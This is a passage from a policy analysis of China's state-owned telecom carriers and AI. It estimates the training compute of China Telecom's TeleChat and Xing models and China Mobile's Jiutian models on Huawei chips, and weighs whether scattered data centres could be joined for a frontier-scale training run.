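State Grid, the main power grid operator, has about 1.31 million kilometres of high-voltage lines, many of them in mountains. According to 李心萍, it sends out nearly 40,000 drones and uses AI to find defects on the lines. The system inspects 10 million towers a year and has cut the number of climbs by workers by 40%. China Southern Power Grid uses AI to forecast electricity demand ten days ahead. In March 2025 it predicted that evening electricity supply would be tight in Guangdong and that Yunnan would have surplus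 renewable power, so it sent the surplus east.

Some of the most useful applications need little compute. The train maker CRRC trained a model on more than 20 years of its own data to predict how air flows around a high-speed train. Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025) reports that the model takes 10 seconds on a single GPU, where the old method took days on a supercomputer. The overall efficiency gain was about 30-fold, much less than the speed-up in the calculation, presumably because engineers still have to do the rest of the design work. With China Telecom, CRRC has also built a rail-equipment model that SASAC says made its production lines 15% more flexible.

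China National Petroleum Corporation's Kunlun project is larger, with an 80-billion-parameter model that China Mobile built. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens it learns from. If China Mobile had trained this model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, a generous assumption, the run would have taken

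6 × 80 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A frontier training run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 200 times as much compute. Adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, so even a hundred industry models wouldn't necessarily use as much in total as one frontier run.

Some companies also have their own compute. China Railway Construction, which builds tunnels and railways, runs an AI computing centre with Chinese hardware. Economic Daily reports that it has used the centre's tools in more than 20 projects, for jobs such as choosing tunnelling machines and diagnosing their faults. SASAC put this project on its first list of 40 recommended AI uses. It could have told the company to rent from the carriers instead, if it had wanted to gather state-owned AI compute there.

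### A robotics consortium without a merger

In February 2026, central enterprises formed a consortium under SASAC's guidance for embodied intelligence, or AI that controls physical machines such as humanoid robots. Its members include private companies, universities and research institutes. Xinhua lists five priorities: valuable applications, datasets, core technologies, cooperation across the industry, and links between industry and finance.

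These priorities show how SASAC coordinates an industry without owning it. Robot makers need factories to test their machines in, and central enterprises have thousands. Central enterprises need robots and software that private companies and universities develop. The consortium can bring them together while each member keeps its owners, staff and equipment. SASAC can create new central enterprises, and did so twice in 2025, but it chose this looser arrangement for robots.

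A similar consortium could develop frontier AI, with the carriers supplying clusters, a private lab supplying researchers, and a contract specifying who gets the finished model. This would meet the fourth test, frontier use, without a merger. It could also meet the third if members agreed to let one body assign their machines. Xinhua does not mention shared computing among the robotics consortium's priorities.

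### A chain of command, or wider adoption?

The case for a chain of command from Beijing to the central enterprises rests on SASAC's powers over them. SASAC approves their plans, follows their projects, monitors their spending and grades their managers, while the Party appoints the most senior ones. It has told the carriers to supply compute for training. At the September press conference, Pang also promised closer integration of the computing, power and telecommunications networks, which a very large training site would need. If Beijing decided to build such a site, SASAC could get central enterprises to provide the land, electricity and chips.

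But these levers don't include the authority to reassign capacity, which is the third test. In its public texts, SASAC doesn't create an office with that power, reserve a share of the carriers' capacity or explain what would happen to displaced customers. It asks the carriers to sell computing to the public, while other central enterprises build their own models, use DeepSeek's or work with a carrier. SASAC also measures success largely by the number of applications, datasets and industry models, which rises when many companies use AI for different purposes.

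The texts therefore give much better support to the second reading, that SASAC is spreading AI across separate companies and using the carriers as suppliers. SASAC could change course without a new law. It could add reserved capacity for a named lab to a carrier's targets and exempt the resulting losses from the managers' scores, though engineers would still have to make the chips work together.

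## What AI models have the carriers trained on Chinese chips, and how good are they?

China Telecom has trained several large language models on Huawei chips, and the newest is competitive with the smaller models of China's private labs. No carrier is known to have trained a frontier model. The largest carrier training run with a published size dates from 2024 and used less than 1% of the compute that a leading 2026 model probably needs. There is much less evidence about China Mobile's and China Unicom's models.

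### TeleChat2, the first big run on Huawei chips

China Telecom trained its first TeleChat models on 640 Nvidia A100 chips. In September 2024 its research institute, TeleAI, released TeleChat2-115B, with 115 billion parameters. It also announced a model with a trillion parameters, which it said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. For more than a year, TeleAI released little on the larger model beyond the announcement. This model is different from Tele-FLM-1T, also with about a trillion parameters, which TeleAI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had trained on Nvidia chips.

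The smaller model is well documented. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, confirm that it learned from 10 trillion tokens, on a cluster of up to 8,000 Huawei Ascend chips in China Telecom's Shanghai computing centre. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives

6 × 115 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about a third of the outside estimate for GPT-4.

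The chips did useful work at about 34% of their theoretical peak speed when 6,144 of them ran together, and at 36% with 512. Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,000 H100s, so the Huawei cluster was slightly less efficient. The lower speed of each chip was a bigger handicap. If the cards were Ascend 910Bs with a peak of about 0.35 PFLOPS each, 6,144 of them would match about 2,200 H100s and would need about 109 days for the whole run.

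Hardware failed often. Wang and colleagues list 184 failures, including 41 in the optical modules and cables that connect the machines and 33 in the chips' high-bandwidth memory. They also report an average of four days between core hardware failures. The two figures can't cover the same set of failures, because 184 failures four days apart would take two years. The average probably covers only some components, or only the later months, when failures were less frequent. The longest stretch without an interruption was 12 days. Engineers still had trouble reading the error codes and finding which machine had caused a fault.

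### TeleChat3 and the mixture of experts

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) describes three new models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1,119 billion parameters. All three are mixture-of-experts models. A "dense" model such as TeleChat2 uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small router network picks a few of them for each token. In the 105B model, the router picks four of the 192 experts in a layer, and a shared expert also processes every token. The model uses only 4.7 billion parameters for each token.

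That saves a lot of arithmetic but adds traffic, because the experts are on different chips and each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. The first version of the software ran this as one exchange among all the chips, whether or not they were in the same server. The engineers replaced it with an exchange between servers, followed by a faster one inside each server, and training sped up by about 15%. They then scheduled the transfers to run while the chips were calculating, which reduced expert traffic from 30% of all communication time to 5%.

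The biggest gain came from fixing a power-saving feature. An Ascend chip lowers its clock speed during a run of very short operations, which the feature treats as a light workload. A mixture-of-experts model produces many short operations, so the chips kept slowing down during training. Changing the firmware raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 chips. Reserving processor cores for training, so that monitoring software couldn't interrupt it, added another 10–15% on large clusters.

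Before one large run, the team also found that the same model learned differently on two kinds of hardware. Its first predictions matched on both, so the fault had to be in the learning step. The engineers traced it to weight decay, a setting that one software framework applied differently. Left unfixed, such a fault can spoil months of computing without causing a crash.

MindSpore (2026), Huawei's open-source project for AI training software, adds that the 105B model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and that tuning raised efficiency by nearly 14 percentage points, but it doesn't give the starting or final level. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* names the chip as the Ascend 910B and the site as Lingang in Shanghai, and notes that the company had not shared its failure rates. TeleChat3's documentation describes the engineering in detail but reports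 less about results than TeleChat2's does.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule of thumb uses only the active parameters:

6 × 4.7 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

So the 105B model took about a sixteenth of the computing that TeleChat2-115B did, although the two are nearly the same size on paper.

Only the 1,119B model sounds like a frontier effort. Its layer sizes imply roughly 35 billion active parameters. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Liu and colleagues don't give a token count. They mention "successful end-to-end training practices" on 8,192 chips, which could mean a finished model or a shorter run that proved the system worked. MindSpore and RCR Wireless describe only the 105B model and a dense 36B model as released.

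### Xing4, the current line

China Telecom has since renamed the series Xing. It released a 29B model in September 2026 and Xing4.1-Preview in late November. Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and can take in a million tokens at once. DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用* dates its formal launch to 4 December. The technical paper *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on 8,192 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C cards.

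The team designed the model to suit the 910C, which is good at multiplying large matrices but has relatively less memory bandwidth and is weaker at most other operations. A model with many narrow layers spends more of its time on those other operations, so the team chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster.

They also adapted the training software to the network. Huawei sells the 910C in supernodes called SuperPoDs, and the links between SuperPoDs are slower than the links inside them. The new software keeps a complete copy of the model in each SuperPoD, split among its chips, and sends only the combined corrections to the model over the slower links. In tests on 1,024 chips, this and two other changes cut the time for one training step from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds.

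Each step covered 16 texts of 262,144 tokens, so based on the step times, the 1,024 chips processed about 171,000 tokens a second. If eight times as many chips were eight times as fast, they would process 10 trillion tokens in about 85 days. Texts this long are unusually slow to process, and labs train mostly on shorter ones, which leaves plenty of room for a smaller speedup. China Telecom could therefore have completed a run of that size on this cluster in roughly three months.

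*TeleChat to Xing4* doesn't report how many tokens the model was trained on. A typical 15 to 30 trillion would require 1.5 to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than was used to train TeleChat2-115B. China Telecom says it is now training Xing4 models with a trillion parameters.

### Jiutian and Yuanjing

China Mobile's Jiutian line has reached version 4.1 and includes a 35-billion-parameter model. In an October 2025 paper, the company's researchers reported that one variant, JT-Safe-35B, was trained on only 6.2 trillion tokens. If the model is dense, its training took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. China Mobile promotes Jiutian as built with domestic chips and software, which is plausible given what the company buys. But it doesn't appear to have published the details that make China Telecom's account convincing, such as the type and number of chips, their efficiency and the faults during training.

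The evidence that China Unicom trained its Yuanjing models on Chinese chips is mixed. In 2024 the company released an image generator, UniT2IXL, which it said it had trained on Ascend chips. That year it also released a Chinese chatbot made by further training Meta's Llama 3. Meta had already done the most compute-intensive part of the training on Nvidia hardware, so the chatbot shows little about training on Chinese chips. Most of the evidence that the larger Yuanjing language models were trained on Chinese chips comes from company announcements.

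China Telecom probably trained these models on Huawei chips, as it claims. Nobody outside the two companies has verified this claim either, and both gain if people believe it. But the papers report faults specific to Ascend hardware, a count of broken parts, and techniques that didn't reach full efficiency, and these details are unlikely to have been invented.

### How much computing the models took

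| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| TeleChat3-105B | 4.7 billion | 15 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| TeleChat3-1119B | about 35 billion | not published; 15 trillion assumed | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 17 billion | not published; 15–30 trillion assumed | 1.5–3 × 10²⁴ |
| JT-Safe-35B | 35 billion, if dense | 6.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
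| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Frontier run, 2026 | unknown | unknown | about 10²⁷ |

These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from practice answers, so the totals for the newer models are probably too low.

TeleChat2-115B used about twice as much computing as DeepSeek V3, and China Telecom released it only three months earlier. It was still the weaker model, which suggests that a lack of chips was not the carrier's only problem.

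### What the company's own tests show

By China Telecom's own account, its models trailed Alibaba's and DeepSeek's on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. Wang and colleagues gave the original TeleChat2-115B a score of 72, against 82 for Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-72B. The improved TeleChat2.5-115B scored 87, against 90.2 for DeepSeek V3. T1-115B, which reasons at length before answering, scored 94, against 97.2 for DeepSeek's R1. In the abstract, they instead highlight that T1 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, the latter ten months old by July 2025.

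A company's own tests can also understate a rival model's performance. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B through their own test software and report 77.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and 76.5 on GSM8K, which tests school maths. Alibaba had published 86.1 and 91.5 for the same model. China Telecom's base model scored 81.0 and 90.3, which is above Qwen on both tests by China Telecom's figures but below it on both by Alibaba's. Small differences in how testers word the questions or read the answers can produce such gaps without bad faith, but they make it unwise to rank models by a developer's table.

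MindSpore claimed that TeleChat3 matched the industry's leading models. RCR Wireless found no direct comparison with GPT-5 or Claude and advised scepticism. Early press coverage reported that TeleChat3 trailed GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The comparison is fair on size, since GPT-OSS-120B has about 117 billion parameters with 5.1 billion active, almost the same as TeleChat3-105B, but GPT-OSS-120B was far from OpenAI's best model at the time.

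Part of the gap may come from training compute. OpenAI reported that GPT-OSS-120B took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or seven times the estimate for TeleChat3-105B. OpenAI's figure may include reinforcement learning, however.

### What independent tests show

Xing4.1-Preview has the best outside test result of any carrier model, from a November 2026 ranking by SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing group. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that the model tied for third with 96.2 points in agent tasks, which require planning and using tools over many steps. It also came third in coding with 73.3 points, ten ahead of fourth place.

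Xing4.1-Preview's rankings are less impressive given the models it was compared with. *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (云鹏, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash tied for first in agent tasks, at 96.6. "Flash" usually denotes a lab's smaller, cheaper model. An older DeepSeek Flash placed fourth in coding. Xing4.1-Preview tied for third in agent tasks with Tencent's Hy3. *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026) gives Hy3's size as 295 billion parameters with 21 billion active, which is almost the same as Xing4.1's. Tencent had already released a preview of Hy4 in August, with 770 billion parameters and 49 billion active.

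The agent scores are also too close together and too near the maximum to separate these models by more than a little. The coding result is stronger evidence, because the scores are lower and the lead over fourth place is large. China Telecom has probably matched private Chinese labs' mid-sized models. That is real progress since TeleChat2, which lost to a smaller Qwen model in China Telecom's own maths test.

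No published test seems to compare Xing4.1-Preview with the strongest American models of late 2026, or with the full-sized models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. Such tests should appear soon, because China Telecom has released the weights and anyone with enough hardware can run the comparison.

Outsiders can use released weights to test what a model can do, but not to check how it was made. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such releases are, found that China Telecom had not documented the training data for TeleChat2.5-115B or released the base model, the version before the final stages of training. It also found no peer-reviewed paper on the model.

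### The researchers and their pay

Li Xuelong, a computer-vision researcher who came from Northwestern Polytechnical University, built up TeleAI as China Telecom's chief scientist. He is the corresponding author of the TeleChat3 report but is not listed on the Xing4 paper, which has roughly 140 authors. A different unit, the Xingchen AGI Lab, led the Xing4 work. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) places the lab in China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Feng Junlan, the leading figure at China Mobile's Jiutian institute, worked at AT&T's research labs in the United States before joining the company.

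The new lab at China Telecom has mostly the same people. Of the 37 TeleAI authors on the TeleChat3 report, 35 are also listed on the Xing4 paper eleven months later. Some may have left before the Xing4 paper came out, and a shared name isn't always the same person, but there is no sign in the author lists of many people leaving.

State pay rules ought to make it hard for the carriers to keep researchers. SASAC limits each central enterprise's total wage bill and holds down the pay of top executives, who earn around a million yuan a year. DeepSeek's job advertisements in early 2025 offered researchers up to about 1.5 million yuan. A carrier that matched this would pay some researchers more than its chairman. Start-ups can also offer shares that may multiply in value.

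However, SASAC lets companies keep some scarce technical staff outside the wage limit, and a subsidiary can use more flexible contracts than its parent. A job at a central enterprise is also more secure than one at a start-up. The limits probably make it harder to hire the few researchers every lab wants, but they probably matter less for keeping a competent engineering team together.

### A frontier model, or proof that the chips work?

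China Telecom has shown that it can train a good mid-sized model on about 8,000 Chinese chips and keep a cluster of that size running for months. DeepSeek, by contrast, tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but went back to Nvidia chips for training after repeated failures, the Financial Times reported in August 2025.

Much of the expertise is Huawei's, though. The TeleChat3 report lists 54 authors, 17 of whom work at Huawei. The company also supplies the chips, the network, the training software and, presumably, the firmware change that gave the largest speed-up. It had already proved the hardware by training Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters that it described in April 2025. Huawei trained that model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than any carrier run in the table.

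The ideas in Xing4 come largely from private labs. Its compressed memory and sparse attention, which reduce the computation needed for long texts, come from DeepSeek. It reduces computation further by reusing the same selection of earlier text across several layers, a method that comes from work by Zhipu. China Telecom's own contribution is mostly making these methods run well on Huawei's machines. That work is valuable, but it depends on others continuing to publish. No carrier has yet shown that it can find some of the methods itself, as a frontier lab must.

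The gap in scale is just as wide. Each Ascend 910C has a peak of about 0.78 PFLOPS, so 8,192 of them have about the same peak compute as 6,500 H100s. A frontier run would take 195,000 H100s, 30 times as many. At 35% efficiency, this Ascend cluster would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁷ operations.

The trillion-parameter Xing4 won't change that by itself. If it has 35 billion active parameters, like the largest TeleChat3, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining will take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than TeleChat2-115B took in 2024.

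## Could the carriers' data centres be joined for one very large training run?

A carrier could probably join two or three of its sites for one training run, if they were large, had similar chips and had plenty of fibre between them. Nobody has shown that this would work across all of a carrier's many sites, which use many kinds of chip. In the largest Chinese experiment described below, researchers joined nine clusters with about 10,000 chips in total, equivalent to some 3,300 H100s, whereas a frontier run needs about 195,000.

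### What pooling would be worth

Suppose that all 112,700 PFLOPS in China Mobile's reported fleet worked on one model at 35% of peak speed, about the efficiency China Telecom reached on Huawei chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (1.127 × 10²⁰ × 0.35) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

That run would be about 15 times the size of TeleChat2-115B's training run, but only a tenth the size of a 2026 frontier run. The frontier run would take the same fleet almost ten months.

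The calculation assumes that the chips are pooled, but they are not. They are spread across many sites, customers are using most of them, and China Mobile rents a large share from other companies. With only the 34 to 74 EFLOPS that China Mobile probably owns, the training run would take 45 to 97 days instead of 29.

Now take a single cluster of 10,000 chips at 0.32 PFLOPS each, a little slower than Huawei's Ascend 910B:

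10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 89 million seconds, or 2.8 years

The model would be obsolete long before the cluster finished training it.

### Why the chips have to exchange results

The simplest way to split up training is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model. One training step then has four parts:

1. Each group reads its own share of a batch of text and predicts the next token at every point.
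2. It calculates how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. The result, called the gradient, has one number for every parameter.
3. The groups send each other their gradients and average them.
4. Every group makes the same change to its copy and starts the next batch.

Without the third part, each group would train a separate model on a fraction of the data. A large run may have 100,000 steps, so one extra second per step adds more than a day.

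Big models don't fit on one chip, so engineers also have to split each copy. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a layer among several chips. Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Both require chips to exchange data within every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers, so the groups only have to exchange results at the edges of their blocks.

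Chips in different cities are too far apart to exchange results within every layer of a model. With 100 layers, four exchanges per layer and 12 milliseconds per exchange, the chips would wait almost five seconds during each pass through the model. The design in Purple Mountain Laboratories' *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025), a white paper from a network research institute in Nanjing, therefore keeps tensor-parallel and expert-parallel traffic inside one data centre and sends only data-parallel or pipeline-parallel traffic between cities.

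Even within a single site, communication takes up 30–50% of the time in large training jobs, according to research cited in *中国填补国产智算系统“关键空白”* (马俊, 2026).

### Bandwidth and delay

A model with a trillion parameters has a trillion gradients. At 16 bits each they fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them over one 400-gigabit link takes

16 trillion ÷ 400 billion = 40 seconds

A modern pair of fibres can carry about 80 such channels at once, which cuts the time for two sites to half a second. When many sites pass gradients around a ring, each has to send nearly twice as much data.

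How much these times matter depends on how long the calculation takes. If the model is dense and each batch has 60 million tokens, China Mobile's entire fleet would need about 9 seconds of calculation per step. Over a single link, the chips would sit idle for 40 seconds after every 9 seconds of calculation. Over 80 channels, they would be idle about 5% of the time, and less if they started sending the first gradients while still calculating the rest.

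Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train this way. If the model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the calculation would take only 0.9 seconds, but there would still be 2 terabytes to send. Even with 80 channels, the exchange would take more than a third of the total time.

Delay matters much less than bandwidth. China Mobile reports an average delay of under 12 milliseconds between its computing nodes. That adds almost nothing to a 40-second transfer, and it is a small part of the wait even for the half-second transfer. A carrier can add bandwidth by putting more channels or fibres into service, but it can't do much about delay over long distances because light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres of fibre.

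The channels also have to be free of other traffic. Purple Mountain Laboratories trained a 101-billion-parameter model on 24 Nvidia H20 chips, split between two clusters connected by more than 2,000 kilometres of fibre. Each step took 68.4 seconds. Competing traffic on the line raised that to 171.1 seconds, and software that reserved capacity for the training job brought it back down to 70.2. Limiting the link to 0.4 gigabits per second slowed each step to 185.3 seconds.

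The carriers have an advantage over private labs here because they own long-distance fibre and can reserve it for themselves. China Unicom says it has built a 400G optical network between the national computing hubs. But Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026) reported in June that fibre capacity between eastern and western China was struggling to keep up with the growth in computing. China Telecom is laying a new-generation cable between Xi'an and Chongqing, with 16 times the capacity of the previous generation. MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) still listed networking between computing centres among the technologies that needed breakthroughs by 2026.

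### Exchanging results less often

Engineers can also avoid most of the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google researchers developed, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then compares its parameters with those it started from and sends only the difference. A coordinator averages the differences from all M sites:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (starting parameters − site's parameters)

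It then uses Δ to update the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the new version back to every site. If the sites exchange results every 100 steps, the 40-second transfer over a single 400-gigabit link happens once per 900 seconds of work and takes up only about 4% of the time.

The copies may drift apart, so that the combined model learns less from the same text. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that this effect can be small or absent. DiLoCo cut total communication more than a hundredfold and still beat ordinary data parallelism in the cases where their formula predicted it would.

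*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a newer version in which sites don't wait for each other. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the bandwidth needed fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. In tests on real models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

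These models are small, however. The most relevant test for the carriers is a Chinese one, described in *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from the National University of Defense Technology, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a Singaporean university trained a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days across as many as nine clusters, using 10,112 chips at the peak. In most of the clusters, each server had eight 200-gigabit network cards, but the connections between clusters ran at only 10 to 25 gigabits per second.

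The clusters exchanged results about every two hours. The slowest cluster spent about 440 seconds, or 6% of the time, sending the parameters, waiting for the update and fetching the new version. When one cluster failed, the others carried on, which mattered because one new cluster broke down 31 times.

The 6% covers only the time lost to exchanges, not any loss in how much the model learned. The finished model scored better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks reported, which suggests any loss in learning was modest. But the published algorithm starts from a "pretrained model", so the 33 days may have continued earlier training.

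The run was also small by frontier standards. Training on 2.3 trillion tokens took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth as many as TeleChat2-115B. A trillion-parameter model would require sending ten times as much data, so each exchange would take more than an hour with the same links and servers. The carriers' faster fibre could cut that to minutes.

Each site needs a full copy of the model, which limits small sites however good the fibre between them is. Li and colleagues put the memory for a 100-billion-parameter model and its training state at 1,600 gigabytes. A trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, which would fill 250 Huawei cards of 64 gigabytes each and leave no memory for the calculation. China Unicom's clusters averaged 57 PFLOPS in early 2025, or about 160 such cards, so the average cluster could not have taken part in training a model that large.

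Small sites could still help with reinforcement learning by generating the practice answers, which takes far less memory than training because they need to hold only the model's parameters. *StreamRL* (2025) moved this work for a 7-billion-parameter model to a separate cluster of cheaper Nvidia H20 chips and got 23–31% more output for the same hardware cost. For a 72-billion-parameter model, sending the updated parameters over an 80-gigabit link would take less than 10 seconds, under 2% of each cycle. This would be the easiest way for a carrier to use its scattered inference sites in a large training run.

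### Mixed chips

The chips in the nine-cluster run ranged from about 0.22 to 0.51 PFLOPS each. If every chip had received the same work in each step, the fastest would have spent more than half the time waiting for the slowest.

Engineers can give faster chips more of the model's layers or more of the training text. *H2* (2025) used this balancing to train a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of several types. The mixed cluster performed better than the combined total of its chip types running separately, because the software could match parts of the model to chips with enough memory. Purple Mountain Laboratories added four cards from the Chinese maker Iluvatar to its 24 H20s and kept 95% of the original output per chip, though that test was tiny.

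The other solution is to let each site work at its own speed. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the Google team trained a small model on eight groups of chips from two generations. The slowest was already 18% behind the fastest, and the team then added further variation. When every group waited for the rest, the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. Without any waiting, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for late results brought the score back up to 37.0 and kept the chips busy.

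The software also has to let chips from different makers communicate. FlagOS, a Chinese open-source project, has a communication library that supports chips from ten makers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Nvidia. Communication between different types of chip is up to 4.57 times as fast in the latest version as in the previous one, so the earlier method was inefficient.

A carrier would therefore do best to keep one type of chip at each site and combine different types only between sites.

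### What the carriers have tried

China Telecom has published the most about joining data centres for training. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* describes a trial that used 1,024 chips to train a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, over 120 kilometres of installed fibre. Training ran at more than 95% of its single-site speed. The company later announced a pilot with a 177-billion-parameter model and the same number of chips over 500 kilometres, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*.

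Shanghai AI Laboratory has also worked with China Telecom and China Unicom on a run that joined different kinds of chip over 1,500 kilometres. Purple Mountain Laboratories mentions the result but complains that organisations announcing such trials disclose few details.

China Mobile's software subsidiary in Suzhou worked with the start-up 0G on DiLoCoX, a version of DiLoCo for larger models. They tested it on a model with 107 billion parameters. 0G acknowledges that the run lasted only 4,000 steps on a small dataset and that the 1-gigabit link was simulated.

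China Unicom makes the boldest claim, saying in its 2026 interim results that it has carried out "cross-region mixed training and inference on heterogeneous GPUs in large-scale production scenarios". It gives no model size, number of chips, distance or efficiency. The phrase could mean that one training job runs on several kinds of chip in different regions, or that the company runs many separate jobs, some training and some inference, on a mixed fleet of chips. The 1,500-kilometre test makes the first reading plausible, but even that reading would be true if a customer had only fine-tuned a modest model on a few dozen chips.

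| Experiment | Model | Chips | Connection | How often sites exchanged results | Time or speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 175 billion parameters | 1,024 | 120 km | Every step | Under 5% |
| Purple Mountain Laboratories | 101 billion | 24 | Over 2,000 km | Every step | 2–11% |
| Li and colleagues | 100 billion | Up to 10,112 | 10–25 gigabits per second | About every two hours | About 6% |

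The losses are low enough that distance alone would not stop a determined carrier. But none of these runs used more than about 2% of the computing power that a frontier run needs, and engineers usually meet new faults when a cluster grows tenfold. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* estimates that linking sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips needs bandwidth of between 100 terabits per second and the petabit range. With 80 channels on each pair of fibres, 100 terabits per second would take about three pairs, and one petabit per second would take about 31.

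### Scheduling many jobs is not the same as joining sites

The carriers' scheduling platforms mostly assign each job to a site, which is easier than joining sites for one training run. A platform might send a hospital's image analysis to Inner Mongolia and a factory's fine-tuning job to Ningxia, and neither job needs the other's results. It could manage a million chips this way without being able to train one large model on them.

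China Telecom says its Xirang 2.0 platform uses 16 algorithms to schedule computing, networks and models together. The platform supports more than 20 types of chip, so it can find a suitable machine for each job, but this doesn't imply that one job can use all 20. The company has also tested an optical network that can switch a channel to a new route in 50 milliseconds, which would be useful for joined training because the carrier could set up a direct path between two sites when a run begins. China Unicom's platform, Xingluo, also allocates work across its network, and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is developing a scheduler for the national computing network.

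China Mobile has gone furthest in reorganising. Its new Office of Computing Power is responsible for "unified planning, extensive development, centralized scheduling and integrated operations" of computing resources. The company set up the office while redefining the role of its cloud subsidiary, and also created a Token Office for its model services. Its scheduling software, the Computing Network Brain, now runs on the company's national, hub and regional platforms.

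The office matters more for authority than for engineering. A joined run would need someone who could tell several of China Mobile's provincial subsidiaries to free their machines on the same day. The office seems the natural body to do this, but China Mobile doesn't say whether the office can remove paying customers, and the office has no authority over the other two carriers.

Software for taking capacity from other users already exists, at least in a laboratory. Purple Mountain Laboratories' scheduler can split a job among centres with different owners, wait until each has lower-priority work it could interrupt, and then start every part together. In one test, someone else had taken the chips a job needed. The scheduler asked the user whether to reclaim them and, once the user agreed, started the job across two sites. But each owner first has to accept a common order of priority and let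 an outside system rearrange its queue. According to the white paper, earlier Chinese trials had not dealt with differences in ownership, and engineers had set up most of those trials by hand.

### Would gigawatt parks remove the need?

One large park could hold enough chips for a frontier training run at today's scale. The run would need about 350 megawatts at the density of the VNET campus, and China Mobile's first three parks are planned to average 500 megawatts.

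But the company seems to be building the parks largely for tenants. To host the run, it would have to put more than half of the chips from its two planned doublings in one park, preferably all of one type, and not rent them out until the run ended.

One park may also soon be too small. Training compute for leading models grew roughly fourfold a year in the early 2020s. Another year at that pace would raise the requirement to about 780,000 H100-equivalents, more than a gigawatt could power at the VNET density. Denser chips would help, but a carrier trying to keep up would probably have to join parks within a year or two.

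American companies already plan to train models across data centres. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich as calling this "inevitable". Microsoft says its network for AI sites has up to 400 terabits per second of bandwidth, which a Chinese carrier could match on one route with 13 pairs of fibres carrying 80 channels each. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds it technically feasible to do a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

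Those 23 sites would be new data centres built for the purpose. Purple Mountain Laboratories expects developers of large general models to use no more than three sites, in one city if possible, with the same owner and similar chips. Two or three of China Mobile's new parks could meet most of those conditions if the company bought similar chips for them, though the parks would probably be in different regions. The company's existing data centres meet few of the conditions.

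## Could Beijing merge these assets without outsiders noticing?

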